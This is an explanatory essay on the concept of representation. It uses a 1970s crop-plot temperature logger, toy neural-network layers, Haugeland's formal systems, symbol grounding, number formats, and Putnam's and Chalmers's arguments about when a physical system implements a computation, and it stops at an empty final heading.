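# What counts as a representation: form, substance, and how much of the target must be recoverable

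## The parts of a representation, and what is called one in a neural network

A representation is something that stands for something else, as a map stands for a region or a numeral for a quantity. Many scientists hold that patterns of activity in brains, or in computer programs called artificial neural networks, stand for things in the world. Philosophers, mathematicians, neuroscientists and computer scientists all use the idea, but they disagree about what makes one thing represent another. Some accept any reliable correlation. Others require that the representation could be wrong, that some system acts on it, or that one could reconstruct the original from it.

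### A temperature record

A weather station's temperature record has few parts, all easy to see. *A Minicomputer-controlled Data Acquisition System* (1978), a U.S. Department of Agriculture technical report by the plant physiologist K. E. Fry, describes a weather station in experimental crop plots. Thermocouples (junctions of two metals, here copper and constantan) sat in ventilated tubes at three heights and produced a voltage that varied with temperature. A digital voltmeter measured the voltage, a minicomputer converted it into degrees, and a teletypewriter recorded the result both as printed figures and as holes in paper tape.

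The physical item that does the representing is the *vehicle*. In Fry's system, the voltage, the numerals and the punched tape were all vehicles. The *target* is what the vehicle is about, in this case the air temperature at a certain height and time. Some marks on such a tape have a different target. *Multipoint digital temperature recorder with punched tape output* (Holden, 1960) describes a recorder that also punched check digits, which are about the other holes on the tape.

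The *content* is what the vehicle conveys about the target, for instance that the air temperature was 21.4 °C. It depends on both the marks and a convention for reading them. Land stations report weather observations in an international code, set out in *Symbolic Format of Land Station Synoptic Weather Observation Report*, in which the digits 10214 convey 21.4 °C. The 1 labels the group as an air temperature, the 0 means that the value is not below zero, and the last three digits give the tens, units and tenths of a degree.

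A representation's content can be false, which philosophers call *misrepresentation*. On 13 September 1922, an observer at El Azizia, Libya, logged 58 °C, which became the world record. The World Meteorological Organization rejected the record in 2012. According to ASU News' *World's hottest temperature cools a bit* (2012), the investigators thought it most likely that an inexperienced observer had misread an obsolete thermometer, perhaps by reading the wrong end of its pointer, and recorded a temperature about 7 °C too high. The log entry was still about that day's temperature, but its content was wrong.

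A representation's target can be hard to determine. A thermocouple's voltage depends on the temperature of its metal junction, and WMO's *Measurement of Temperature* warns that an ordinary thermometer without a shield can differ from the surrounding air by as much as 25 degrees in extreme conditions. The voltage from a sunlit thermocouple therefore indicates the junction's temperature accurately but the air's poorly. Whether we call it a correct or a faulty representation depends on which temperature we take it to represent.

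A representation also needs a *user*, somebody or something that takes it to stand for its target. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, defines the user as whatever process or entity receives the representation and performs the task at hand. The user need not be a person. People consulted Fry's printed sheets in binders, while a small office computer read the tapes and did the statistics. A representation can also have a different target for a new user. Baker and colleagues imagine a security system that uses a recording of someone's brain activity only to identify the person, whatever that activity represented inside the brain.

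### Inside a neural network

An artificial neural network turns one list of numbers into another in stages, which engineers call *layers*. The first list might hold the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and the last a score for "dog" and a score for "cat". Each layer consists of units. A unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. In symbols, a layer that receives the list *x* computes

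*h* = *f*(*Wx* + *b*),

where *W* holds the weights, *b* the constants, and *f* is the simple function. Training adjusts the weights and constants until the outputs are good. After that they stay fixed, while *h* changes with every input. The numbers in *h* are *activations*, and the whole list is an *activation vector*. A layer of a thousand units yields a thousand numbers, so one can picture the vector as a point in a space of a thousand dimensions, and researchers often talk about directions in that space. Baker and colleagues use "internal state" as a neutral name for such measurements, one that leaves open whether they represent anything.

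A toy layer makes this concrete. Let it receive two readings from one of Fry's stands, *u* from the upper tube and *l* from the lower, and let it have two units:

*p* = max(0, *u* − *l*) and *q* = max(0, *l* − *u*).

With 24 degrees above and 27 below, the activation vector (*p*, *q*) is (0, 3). Suppose the next stage gives *p* a weight of zero and switches on a lamp whenever *q* exceeds 2.

A *probe*, or decoder, is a small separate model that a researcher trains to read some property from the activations. She runs the network on many inputs for which she already knows the property, fits the probe on some of the recorded activations, and tests it on the rest. Most probes are linear: they compute a weighted sum of the activations and add a constant. On the toy layer, the linear probe *q* − *p* gives the exact difference between the two readings. No probe can give the readings themselves,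 because 14 degrees above and 17 below also produce (0, 3). Baker and colleagues cite a similar claim by Patel and colleagues about a real network trained only to sort images into categories. Linear probes could read an object's pose from the network's intermediate layers, but not from its input or output.

An *intervention* is a deliberate change to a network's activations, made to see what the network then does. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) mention three common kinds in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. Ablation removes an activation, usually by setting it to zero. Patching replaces it with the value the network computed for another input, and steering adds a chosen vector. In the toy layer, changing *q* from 3 to 0 turns the lamp off. Changing *p* to any value has no effect on the lamp, even though a probe can read from *p* how much warmer the upper air is.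 Probing therefore shows what information a layer contains, but researchers need interventions to learn what the rest of the network does with it.

The distinction between vehicle and content also applies to neural networks, and the philosopher Iwan Williams argued in 2024 that the people who study them need it. His post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* examines the word "feature" in two influential papers on interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside. Olah and colleagues (2020) mostly use the word for parts of the network, which are connected by weights, but they also describe neurons that recognise "dog related features", meaning parts of dogs. Elhage and colleagues (2022) mostly use it for properties of the input, such as the colour red, but occasionally for directions in activation space. In Williams's terms, the parts of the network are vehicles and the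 properties of the input are contents. What a model represents (dogs, or merely fluffy-looking things?) is therefore a separate question from which units or directions do the representing, and the two questions may call for different methods.

Williams uses "content" for the external thing itself. Describing the El Azizia record requires distinguishing content from target, because the target was the air that afternoon and the content was a temperature the air probably never reached.

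### One word in three fields

Machine learning uses the term most loosely. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) describe a representation as an internal encoding of data that a model can use to perform some operation. They quote a 2015 paper by LeCun and colleagues that defines deep learning in terms of "multiple levels of representation", the first being the raw input. On the most permissive reading, which Baker and colleagues spell out, any non-constant function of the data represents the data, so both units of the toy layer qualify automatically. Williams and colleagues suspect that machine-learning researchers nonetheless chose the word because they assume that activations carry content in a stricter sense.

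In mathematics a representation is a map that preserves structure. The standard case concerns a group, which is a set of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a square. A representation ρ assigns an invertible matrix to every operation in such a way that

ρ(*gh*) = ρ(*g*)ρ(*h*),

so that combining two rotations and then looking up the matrix gives the same result as looking up both matrices and multiplying them. The definition makes no mention of truth or of users, and it allows the map to send different operations to the same matrix. A related idea turns up in work on networks and brains. Some internal states preserve relations among the things they represent: when the object in an image turns, the state changes in a corresponding way. Baker and colleagues note that philosophers know this property as "iconic" format and machine-learning researchers as "equivariance".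 Fry's thermocouples had a simple version of it, since a warmer junction gave a higher voltage.

Philosophers of mind usually require more of a representation than either field does. In their usage, a representation has content that can be false, and a state does not have such content merely because it tracks something. The greenness of a leaf carries information about past sunlight, but it cannot be false. Landau and Keren add that a state must also play the right kind of role in the system that contains it.

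An argument can go wrong by using "representation" in one sense for its evidence and in another for its conclusion. Landau and Keren make this criticism of *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* by Huh and colleagues (2024). Huh and colleagues took pairs of inputs, measured how similar each model's activations were for the two, and compared these similarities across models. Larger and better models agreed more, and the paper proposes that they are converging on the structure of a single underlying reality. Landau and Keren accept the measurements as facts about internal encodings, but deny that such measurements can establish what any of the encodings is about, which the conclusion about reality requires. Gröger and colleagues (2026) have since challenged the measurements themselves. They showed that chance alignment grows with model size, and when they corrected for it, much of the reported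 agreement disappeared, though some local agreement remained.

Even within the brain sciences, "representation" can mean anything from a bare correlation between a neuron and a stimulus to a full model of the world that an animal can consult offline. Fallon, Ryan and Krakauer (2023), in *What are we talking about?*, report that members of their group hold opposing views on the definition. The philosophers Luis Favela and Edouard Machery at first judged scientists' use of the word confused and unclear. By the time of a podcast from The Transmitter (2025), they thought slightly different uses might be acceptable and might even help disciplines communicate.

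### Information, usability and use

Baker and colleagues take a similar view and offer a scheme for distinguishing the uses. They begin with four aspects of an internal state. It may carry *information*, meaning it depends statistically on something in the world. That information may be *useful*, meaning relevant to the system's goals. A rat searching a maze for food needs to know the layout but not the texture of the walls, though the texture becomes relevant if the rat starts looking for a place to climb out. The state may have a *usable format*, one that later stages can process. And later stages may *actually use* it. Any of these can occur without the next. The signals leaving the retina contain the information an animal needs to identify an object, but extracting it takes a great deal of further processing. Unit *p* in the toy layer has a very simple format, but the lamp doesn't use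 it.

They build three levels from these aspects. At Level 1, an internal state *r* represents *x* if *r* depends statistically on *x* and the dependence is not spurious. By this definition, a racing heart represents excitement. The loose definition is convenient for engineers, who can compare the mathematical properties of different layers without first arguing over whether the layers represent anything. The drawback is that a state represents everything it reliably correlates with. A cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one would represent an edge in the image, the boundary of an object and a scrap of texture, all at once. Level 1 also gives no way to call a representation wrong. Someone who puts on glasses that flip the image will reach to the wrong side of a cup, yet her visual system carries as much information about the cup's position as before.

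Level 2 requires that the state be usable, meaning that it bears on the system's goals, has a format the system could plausibly read, or both. The usual test is a linear probe, which stands in for the next layer or the next brain area. Baker and colleagues point out that the probe may be too weak, because single neurons can compute nonlinear functions, and also too strong, because sparse wiring keeps a neuron from sampling a whole population at will. Judging the state against a goal makes misrepresentation possible again. Suppose that the fusiform face area, a brain region that responds to faces, reacted to a face-like electrical socket exactly as it does to a face. At Level 1 it would correctly represent "face or socket", but relative to the task of spotting people, it would misrepresent the socket. The verdict therefore depends on which task and decoder the researcher picked, and Level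 2 provides no way to settle a dispute over that choice.

At Level 3, the state must affect the system's behaviour. When a monkey judges which way a field of dots is drifting, many of its neurons carry information about the motion, but neurons in area MT have a special claim to represent it because experimenters can change the monkey's decisions by interfering with them. Causal evidence can still leave the content open. Researchers have known for decades that the optic tectum, a region of the frog's brain, responds to small dark moving spots and drives the frog's strike, but they still argue over whether the content is closer to "frog food" or "small moving objects". Level 3 also excludes some states that look important, such as a phrase that someone has memorised by sound in a language she does not yet know, because the phrase has little effect on her behaviour until she learns the language.

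Baker and colleagues say that the later levels are not necessarily more correct, and that a state at a later level need not satisfy the earlier ones. For example, the activity of certain cells in a mouse's brain can trace a maze route the mouse has never taken. This activity may help the mouse plan, which fits Level 2, but it does not depend on the present surroundings as Level 1 studies normally assume. At a 2024 computational neuroscience conference, Baker and colleagues asked visitors to their poster to mark the level at which they think about representations and the level at which they publish. The answers varied widely, but nobody claimed to publish at a higher level than they think. The poll was small and informal, but its results fit the fact that causal evidence is harder to get than correlations, at least in brains.

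The levels sort states by what information they carry and what happens to that information. They leave two questions open, both of which Fry's record raises. His voltage, his numerals and his tape had almost nothing physical in common, yet each could convey the same 21.4 degrees. If a representation is a *substance*, a physical thing such as a signal or a strip of tape, there were three. If it is a *form*, an abstract structure handled by rules, as in the formal systems of logic, there may have been only one, carried by three media.

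The other question is how much of the target must be recoverable. Fry's office computer reduced the tapes to hourly averages, from which nobody can recover the separate readings, and the toy layer's (0, 3) fits infinitely many pairs of temperatures. If a representation must permit reconstruction of its target, neither represents the original readings. Both count under the weaker requirement that a representation support interesting and mostly true conclusions, since the averages show which hours were hottest and (0, 3) is enough to conclude that the lower air was three degrees warmer.

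## Form and substance: rule-governed structures and the media that carry them

People who count Fry's voltage, numerals and tape as a single record say that the same structure was present in all three. Games are the simplest structures that can stay the same when the medium changes.

### Formal systems

In *Semantic engines*, John Haugeland (1981) described a *formal system* as a kind of game in which one manipulates tokens according to rules to see what arrangements one can reach. To define such a game, one must specify the tokens, the starting position, and the legal moves in any given position.

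Haugeland's simplest example is peg solitaire. The board has thirty-three holes, with a peg in every hole except the centre one. The player moves by jumping one peg over a neighbour into an empty hole and removing the neighbour. The goal is to finish with a single peg in the centre. Nothing outside the game affects which moves are legal, and neither does the colour, weight or price of a peg. A peg is always clearly either in a hole or not, and a player can check any move in a finite number of steps. Haugeland calls a system with all these properties *digital*.

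Two digital systems can look different and still be essentially the same. Haugeland describes another game, with two baskets and thirty-three dominoes, each bearing a letter and a numeral. All the dominoes except D4 start in one basket. A move takes three in sequence, such as D2, D3 and D4, and switches each to the opposite basket, provided that the middle one and one other are in the start basket and the third is not. This game is essentially peg solitaire. Each domino corresponds to a hole, and a domino in the start basket corresponds to a peg in that hole, so switching D2, D3 and D4 amounts to jumping the peg in D2 over the one in D3. Haugeland calls two systems *formally equivalent* if their positions correspond one to one, their starting positions correspond, and whenever a change from one position to another is possible in either system, the corresponding change is possible in the other.

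An individual chess piece is a *token*, and the kind of piece it counts as, such as a pawn, is its *type*. In some sets every pawn is a different figurine, but all are tokens of one type because the rules allow them the same moves. The distinction also applies to writing. In *The Bit (and Three Other Abstractions) Define the Borderline*, the computer scientist Russ Abbott (2019) discusses the philosopher Linda Wetzel's puzzle of how the one variable *x* can occur three times in the formula ∃*x*(*Ax* & *Bx*). The usual answer is that there are three tokens of a single type, but Abbott doubts that anyone has properly explained what the type is.

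Haugeland later used the term *medium independence* for the fact that one formal system can exist in many materials. The philosopher Danielle Williams recounts his example in *Two senses of medium independence*. Two penthouses play chess with thirty-two radio-controlled helicopters as pieces and sixty-four rooftops as squares, and the game is still chess. In football, by contrast, a longer or narrower field changes the game, because what the players can do depends on distances.

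Haugeland classes algebra as a formal system, like chess, although algebra's symbols stand for something and chess pieces need not. The rules of algebra let a student cancel a term that appears on both sides of an equation, whatever the letters stand for. If the starting equations are true and the rules never lead from truths to a falsehood, anyone or anything that follows the rules will produce only truths. A machine can therefore be useful for arithmetic without understanding numbers.

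### Physical symbols and what they are about

The psychologist Stevan Harnad's *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990) gives an eight-part definition of a *symbol system* that includes its physical side. The system consists of arbitrary physical tokens, such as scratches on paper, holes on a tape or events in a digital computer. Explicit rules determine how the tokens change, and the rules are themselves tokens or strings of tokens. The rules combine and recombine tokens according to their shapes alone, not their meanings. Some tokens are atomic, and others are strings of atoms. The whole system must also be systematically interpretable, for instance as standing for objects or describing states of affairs.

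These conditions exclude many systems that rules can describe. One can describe a thermostat as following the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees", but no part of the thermostat spells out that rule. For the same reason, the toy layer and its lamp are not a symbol system, even though "switch on if *q* exceeds 2" describes them accurately.

In 1976, as *How the symbol grounding of living organisms can be realized* (2015) recounts, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, conjectured that information processing by a system of this kind, a *physical symbol system*, is all that general intelligent action requires. Harnad thought this left something out, because if the shapes of the tokens are arbitrary and the rules depend only on shape, the system itself does nothing to connect a token with its target. He compares the problem to learning Chinese from a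 Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, in which every definition leads only to more Chinese characters. An adult might manage it by relying on a first language and knowledge of the world, as codebreakers do, but Harnad thinks it would be impossible for somebody learning a first language.

This is the *symbol grounding problem*. Harnad's solution begins with the senses. A person who sees a horse forms an "iconic" representation, an internal analogue of the shape on the retina, which is enough to tell two horses apart. A "categorical" representation keeps only the features that reliably distinguish horses from everything else. The word "horse" gets its meaning by naming that category, and longer descriptions get their meaning from such names. Harnad suggested using neural networks to learn these features, and so did not think the networks themselves had the grounding problem. *The Vector Grounding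 Problem* (2023) raises the question again for networks, and contrasts Harnad's position with that of the philosopher John Searle, who criticized symbolic and network-based systems alike.

Fry's digits were connected to the air by the thermocouple that produced them and by the people who knew how to read them. On Harnad's view, the tape's meaning was still extrinsic, like a book's, because it depended on the minds of its readers.

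### The tape and the table

The best-known formal system with a tape is the Turing machine, which the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936. Its *tape* is a strip of squares, as long as the machine needs, and each square holds one symbol or is blank. The machine examines one square at a time and is always in one of a finite number of states. Its *table* lists, for every combination of state and symbol, what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. The tape holds the tokens and the table fixes the rules. Here is the table of a machine that adds a check digit to a row of 0s and 1s:

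| State | Square holds 0 | Square holds 1 | Square is blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | move right, stay in Even | move right, enter Odd | write 0 and stop |
| Odd | move right, stay in Odd | move right, enter Even | write 1 and stop |

The machine starts in state Even at the left end of 1011, passes three 1s, reaches the blank in state Odd and writes a 1. Every finished row contains an even number of 1s, so an odd number found later means that the row contains an error. The same table works for temperatures and bank balances because its rules don't depend on what the digits represent.

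Turing's tape is an abstract object that has no thickness, never tears and never runs out. Haugeland describes an equivalent machine with storage bins instead of a tape and "execution units" instead of states. Turing also proved that there are *universal* machines, which can imitate any other Turing machine when given a suitable program on the tape. The rules of the imitated machine become tokens for the universal one. In *Computational Reflections*, the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith points out that the division of a computer's memory into program and data is an interpretation, since nothing in the bit patterns themselves determines it.

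Smith also argues that such machines can only handle *numerals*, concrete marks or states that stand for numbers, because numbers themselves are abstract. People describe a machine as adding numbers because they interpret the numerals. This distinction matters even for the theory of what computers cannot do. Turing proved that no machine can decide, for every program, whether the program will eventually stop. Smith notes that the problem becomes trivial if one may represent programs in any way at all. For instance, a notation could assign numerals beginning with a 1 to all the programs that stop, and only to those. A machine would then only have to check the first digit, although no machine could translate ordinary programs into that notation. Smith concludes that such limits concern how concrete things represent abstract ones, not just the abstract realm.

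### Older versions of the distinction

Aristotle distinguished a bronze statue's matter, the bronze, from its form, the shape. In *On the Soul* he applied the distinction to perception, saying that a sense receives the form of a thing without its matter, as wax takes the imprint of a signet ring without the iron or gold. His word *ousia*, usually translated as "substance", applied less to the bronze than to the statue or its form, whereas "substance", when contrasted with form, now means something close to matter.

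The linguist Ferdinand de Saussure claimed that a language is a form and not a substance. In the *Course in General Linguistics* (1916), which his colleagues compiled after his death, he observed that people can write the letter *t* in many ways, with a pen or a chisel, as long as readers can tell it from *l* and *d*. He compared language to chess, in which ivory pieces can replace wooden ones but an extra piece changes the game. In the 1940s the Danish linguist Louis Hjelmslev extended the claim from sounds to meanings. The Welsh word *glas* covers blue and some of what English speakers call green and grey, so the two languages impose different forms on the same range of colours.

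Speech may be less like chess than this tradition supposes. In Haugeland's stricter sense, a digital system needs ways of writing and reading tokens that can succeed perfectly. *Some quotes from John Haugeland's 'Artificial Intelligence'*, an Indiana University web page, compares this requirement with the assumption that speech sounds are discrete tokens that people store and read essentially without error. It finds no evidence for that assumption except linguists' intuitions.

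### Is the record a form or a thing?

The main argument for identifying a representation with its form is that the representation survives copying. Suppose Fry's office had copied a tape into a computer's memory, where voltages replaced the holes, and then burned the paper. The temperature record would have survived, so it cannot have been the paper. It cannot have been the memory either, since someone could have punched the contents onto a fresh tape and switched the computer off. The sequence of digits lasts through both copies, and one needs it to explain the computer's output. *Symbol grounding in computational systems* (2025) lists toothed wheels, holes in cards, transistors and neurons as possible physical parts of a computer, and holds that how the parts carry out an operation is irrelevant at the level of symbols.

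The argument for substance is that only the physical medium can do anything. A badly punched hole can jam a tape reader, whatever number it encodes. Paper tears, ink fades, and voltages pick up noise from nearby cables. Abbott complains that Turing did not address how a physical device could manipulate abstract symbols, and concludes that, strictly speaking, it doesn't. A light switch changes the world in a way that we understand as the light being on or off, and computers likewise perform operations that we understand as manipulating symbols.

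The copying argument shows that the record is not identical with any particular tape, but it does not show that the record can exist without any medium, whether a tape, a memory or a sheet of paper. If someone destroys every copy, the record is gone, but the sequence 10214, considered as a mathematical object, is unaffected. Abbott mentions a similar arrangement in American copyright law, which protects a novel rather than any one printed copy, but only if the author has fixed the novel in some tangible medium.

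The argument for form also has difficulty explaining targets. Two stations may both report 10214 on the same afternoon. The reports have the same form, but each is about the air at its own site. Their targets differ because the reports came from different thermocouples, which is a physical fact.

### An analogue signal and an unreadable tape

The argument for form fits Fry's punched digits but not his thermocouple voltage. The voltage is *analogue*, meaning that it varies continuously and no set of types sorts every possible voltage into one kind or another. Haugeland explains the difference with two poker games. In both, blue stands for a hundred, red for ten and white for one, but one game uses plastic chips and the other uses tablespoons of coloured sand. A player can bet exactly 613 with chips, but if the sand can be measured only to within 2 percent, the six blue tablespoons in that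 bet are uncertain by 12 units, four times the value of all its white sand.

Analogue signals also lose accuracy when they are copied. A copy of a voltage is a slightly different voltage, and a copy of the copy may be further off. A tape punch can make a clean new hole from a ragged old one, because both count as the same type. The voltmeter and the computer converted every voltage in a small range to 21.4 degrees and discarded the differences within that range, so the step from thermocouple to numeral was not copying. If a form has to be digital, Fry's sheet and tape carried one form in two media, and the voltage was not a token of any form.

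One could widen the idea of form to include continuous relations, such as "a warmer junction gives a higher voltage", which many materials can also carry. But according to Danielle Williams's summary of his argument, the philosopher Corey Maley objects that in analogue computers the physical quantity itself is what represents. A differential analyser, a machine that solves equations with connected moving parts, represents a variable by how far a part has turned or shifted. Whether the part can represent a given variable depends on its size, shape and location, so a description without these properties does not capture the representation.

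Analogue and digital signals also fail differently. The philosopher Fintan Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, notes that an analogue scheme can limit the harm from noise, because a slightly wrong vehicle has only slightly wrong content. Digits usually come through perfectly, but a single wrong one can cause a large error, as when 10214 (21.4 °C) becomes 10914 (91.4 °C).

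Suppose an archivist finds one of Fry's tapes but no longer has the code. The holes are still distinct, and a machine could copy them perfectly, so the form is intact. But the form doesn't determine what the tape is about. Haugeland imagines a machine that prints strings such as 84−1×5=, which look like garbled arithmetic. With fifteen symbols, there are over a trillion ways to swap their usual meanings. Most produce nonsense, but one turns every string he lists into a true equation. On that reading, 84−1×5= means 8 − 4 = 3 + 1. Haugeland thinks such an interpretation is preferable, partly because it lets us draw conclusions about numbers from the strings, and about the strings from numbers.

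The archivist could proceed in the same way. If certain groups of digits rise every afternoon and fall every night, temperature is a good guess, and old weather reports could confirm it. Her success would depend on knowing about weather, as Harnad says of people who decipher ancient languages. It would also depend on a physical connection between the digits and the air in Fry's plots, which existed before she guessed anything. If damp had torn the paper until no machine could distinguish holes from rips, the digits would be lost even though their substance, the paper, survived.

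### Representations that need both

These cases favour the view that a representation is a physical thing with a certain form. The form determines which differences count, so that a ragged hole and a clean one are the same digit. The physical thing has effects, a location and a history, which help to determine which air the digit is about. On this view, Fry had two tokens of one record, one on the sheet and one on the tape, and an analogue voltage from which he derived both. Hjelmslev held something similar about language, since he used "substance" for material that a form has already divided up. Even noise requires both a form and a physical thing, because a smudge is a physical event but counts as an error only relative to the mark that ought to be there.

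Defenders of this view still have to explain what gives a thing its form. For Haugeland, two pieces belong to the same type if the rules treat them alike, and an automatic tape reader does treat a ragged hole and a clean one alike, whether or not anyone is watching. Abbott regards types as concepts, which exist only in minds, so a tape has symbols on it only for someone who understands it that way. (Whether a clever enough interpreter could find any form in any object is a further question.)

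Danielle Williams distinguishes two senses in which a description can be medium independent. It may describe an abstract object, such as a Turing machine, which a physical system may or may not implement. Or it may describe a physical mechanism with some details left out, as a description of nerve signals might give the timing of the impulses but not the kind of cell. The second kind still describes something physical, so it raises no puzzle about how an abstract object could have effects. It suits the combined view better, though it is little use to a mathematician trying to prove something about all possible machines.

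### The activation vector as a form

When researchers say that a vector of activations represents something, they are already abstracting from the physical hardware. Suppose a chip holds the toy layer's activation of 3. Its circuits treat voltages in one range as 0 and voltages in another as 1. In bfloat16, a sixteen-bit number format common in machine learning, the pattern 0100000001000000 stands for 3. The same pattern stands for 16,448 when read as an ordinary whole number, and for two @ signs when read as text. One has to choose a format before one can read the bits as a list of numbers and picture that list as a point in space. A direction in that space is even further removed from the hardware. Mallory calls it a geometric abstraction over the actual values, which may involve many neurons at once.

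Smith's distinction applies here too, since the formula *h* = *f*(*Wx* + *b*) is about numbers, while the chip manipulates numerals that stand for them and often has to round. Haugeland's point that one object can be several machines at different levels of description limits what Harnad showed about networks. Harnad argued that networks are not symbol systems because their patterns do not decompose and recombine according to a systematic syntax. That argument is about units and connections, but the digital computer that runs the network manipulates bits by strict formal rules, whether or not the activations have such a syntax.

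Language models make the contrast less sharp than it looked in 1990. Before a model processes a text, a program splits it into pieces called tokens and typically gives each an arbitrary number, much as Harnad's definition requires of a symbol. Mallory classes some of these schemes as purely nominal, meaning that relations among the vehicles do not match any relations among the things they stand for. Inside the model, however, some activations have an analogue structure, and attention heads compute with the relations between vectors. Mallory argues that we should therefore not expect a single kind of vehicle or a single format throughout a network.

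The hardware makes no difference to most questions about what a network represents. A claim that a certain direction stands for dogs, for example, is about the vector, not the chip. If two chips produce the same activations, a probe fitted on one will work on the other, and setting a unit to zero will have the same effect on both, even if one chip runs hotter or uses different voltages.

But the number format can change the result. Suppose the upper air in Fry's plot is 24.2 degrees and the lower air is 26.3. The difference is 2.1, so the lamp should go on. Between 16 and 32, though, bfloat16 has numerals only for multiples of one eighth. A chip that uses it stores the readings as 24.25 and 26.25, finds a difference of exactly 2, and leaves the lamp off. The 32-bit format has steps of about two millionths in this range, so the lamp goes on. Engineers often *quantise* a network, which means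 storing its weights, and sometimes its activations, in fewer bits to save memory and time. Eight bits allow 256 values, and four bits allow only 16. Two activations that differed slightly may then become identical, and the network loses whatever depended on the difference.

Two chips that use the same number format can still get different sums if they add the numbers in a different order. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1000 and then adds another 4, it rounds back to 1000 each time. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1008 and rounds to 1010. These differences are usually tiny, but they matter when an output is close to a threshold.

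Precision and rounding are still facts about numerals, and so about form at a lower level. The substance matters when the digital scheme breaks down. If a stray particle flips the second bit in the pattern for 3, the stored number becomes practically zero, and the lamp goes off. The substance also matters in experimental chips that store each weight as an electrical conductance instead of a numeral. Applying a voltage across the conductance produces a current proportional to the product of the two, and currents that meet in a wire add up, so the circuit performs a layer's multiplications and additions directly. An activation in such a chip is a physical quantity, like Fry's thermocouple voltage, and noise can make it slightly different each time the chip receives the same input.

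## When a physical system can be said to have a given form

An automatic tape reader treats a ragged hole and a clean one alike, which is a good reason to say that Fry's tape had the form of a string of digits. But people can sort the states of an object into types in countless other ways. Some philosophers have argued that if every way of sorting counts, every object has every form.

### Every object runs every program

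Hilary Putnam made this argument in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988). It concerns *finite automata*, which have states and a table of rules, as Turing machines do, but no tape. Suppose that an automaton has two states, A and B, and that each leads to the other. If it starts in A, it runs through A, B, A, B. Now suppose that a rock lies in the sun and passes through four physical states, p1, p2, p3 and p4, each of them the exact condition of the whole rock at one moment. The argument that the rock runs the automaton has four premises:

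1. An object runs an automaton if some mapping assigns its physical states to the automaton's states in such a way that the object goes through the automaton's states in the right order.
2. Any mapping will do, even one that assigns physical states with nothing else in common to the same automaton state.
3. The object is never in exactly the same physical state twice during the run.
4. Given its surroundings, each of the object's physical states causes the next.

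Suppose a rock passes through four physical states, p1 to p4, as it warms, and we map p1 and p3 to A, and p2 and p4 to B. The rock then goes through A, B, A, B, and each state causes the next, so it has run an automaton that alternates between A and B. By the same method, a rock that passes through a million distinct states can run a million steps of any automaton.

The third premise matters because a repeated state could block the mapping. If the rock went through p1, p2, p1, p2 and the automaton through A, B, A, C, then p2 would have to count as both B and C. Putnam thought ordinary objects are never in exactly the same state twice, because changing outside influences, such as light and gravity, leave a different trace at every moment.

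Putnam was arguing against functionalism, a view he had once held, which says that having a mind means having the right functional organisation. If a rock has every functional organisation, then functional organisation can't be what distinguishes minds from rocks. John Searle made a similar argument in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990). He claimed that the wall behind him contained so many moving molecules that some pattern among them must have the same structure as WordStar, a word processor of the time. Searle concluded that nothing is a computer because of its physics alone, and that an observer has to assign the symbols. Abbott's view that types exist only in minds is similar.

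An older argument reaches the same result without automata. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell claimed that science reveals only the structure of the physical world, meaning the pattern of relations among its parts, and not the nature of the parts or the relations. The mathematician Max Newman objected in 1928 that this would leave us knowing almost nothing. For example, the relation "older than" puts three sisters in order. In mathematics a relation is just a set of pairs, so the pairs (cup, key), (key, coin) and (cup, coin) form a relation with the same structure among a cup, a key and a coin. We can produce any other structure the same way, given enough objects. If we know only that *some* relation with a certain structure exists among a collection of things, we therefore know only how many things there are. Russell conceded the point in a letter to Newman.

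Newman's objection applies to Haugeland's games too. The dominoes were formally equivalent to peg solitaire because both games already had rules when Haugeland compared them. If we could invent the legal moves afterwards, any collection with as many members as the board has positions would count as a game of peg solitaire.

One solution is to allow only certain relations, such as being older than something or being its cause. This gives up Russell's claim that we know nothing but structure, since you can't tell from a relation's structure whether it is one of the allowed ones. But it suits people who want to say that some objects compute and others don't, because they can require that causes and effects within the object follow the automaton's rules.

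### States that never occurred

David Chalmers took this approach in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996). He pointed out that an automaton's table gives the next state for every state and every input, whether or not they ever occur, so the mapping must also hold for states that the object could have been in but wasn't. Putnam's mapping fails this test. If a cloud had covered the sun after p2, the rock would have entered a fifth state that the mapping does not cover.

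The new requirement excludes less than one might expect. Chalmers showed that, for automata without inputs, an object with a reliable clock and a dial that stays where it is set can meet it. For the automaton that alternates between A and B, we can count even ticks as A and odd ticks as B when the dial is at 1, and the reverse when it is at 2. Turning the dial to 2 at the start would have produced B, A, B, A, just as starting the automaton in B would have. The clock and dial therefore also match what the automaton would have done in circumstances that never arose.

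Adding inputs makes the mapping only slightly harder to find. The check-digit machine described earlier reads a row of 0s and 1s and switches between Even and Odd at every 1. Suppose a clerk copies each digit into a notebook as it arrives and does nothing else. If we map every row with an even number of 1s to Even and every other row to Odd, the notebook would be in the right state after every possible row, including rows that nobody ever sent. But the notebook only records the digits, so whoever applies the mapping has to count the 1s.

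We can exclude the notebook by fixing the outputs beforehand, because the machine finishes by writing a check digit that anyone can read and the notebook doesn't. But if the clerk also writes the correct digit at the end, by whatever method he likes, he and the notebook together behave exactly like the machine. We can still map the notebook onto Even and Odd, but we can also map it onto a running total of the 1s, as if the clerk were adding them up and checking the sum at the end. Matching the machine's behaviour therefore doesn't determine which procedure the clerk and notebook follow.

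Chalmers's remedy was to require more internal structure. In what he calls a *combinatorial state automaton*, a state is a list of values. Each value must belong to a separate part of the object, and the parts must affect one another as the rules require. This excludes many mappings. For example, suppose the rules make one part's next value depend on another part's present value. If somebody kept two copies of the notebook and mapped one to each part, the mapping would fail because changing a digit in one copy would not affect the other. The remedy leaves open how to divide an object into parts.

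### Causal abstraction and the interchange intervention

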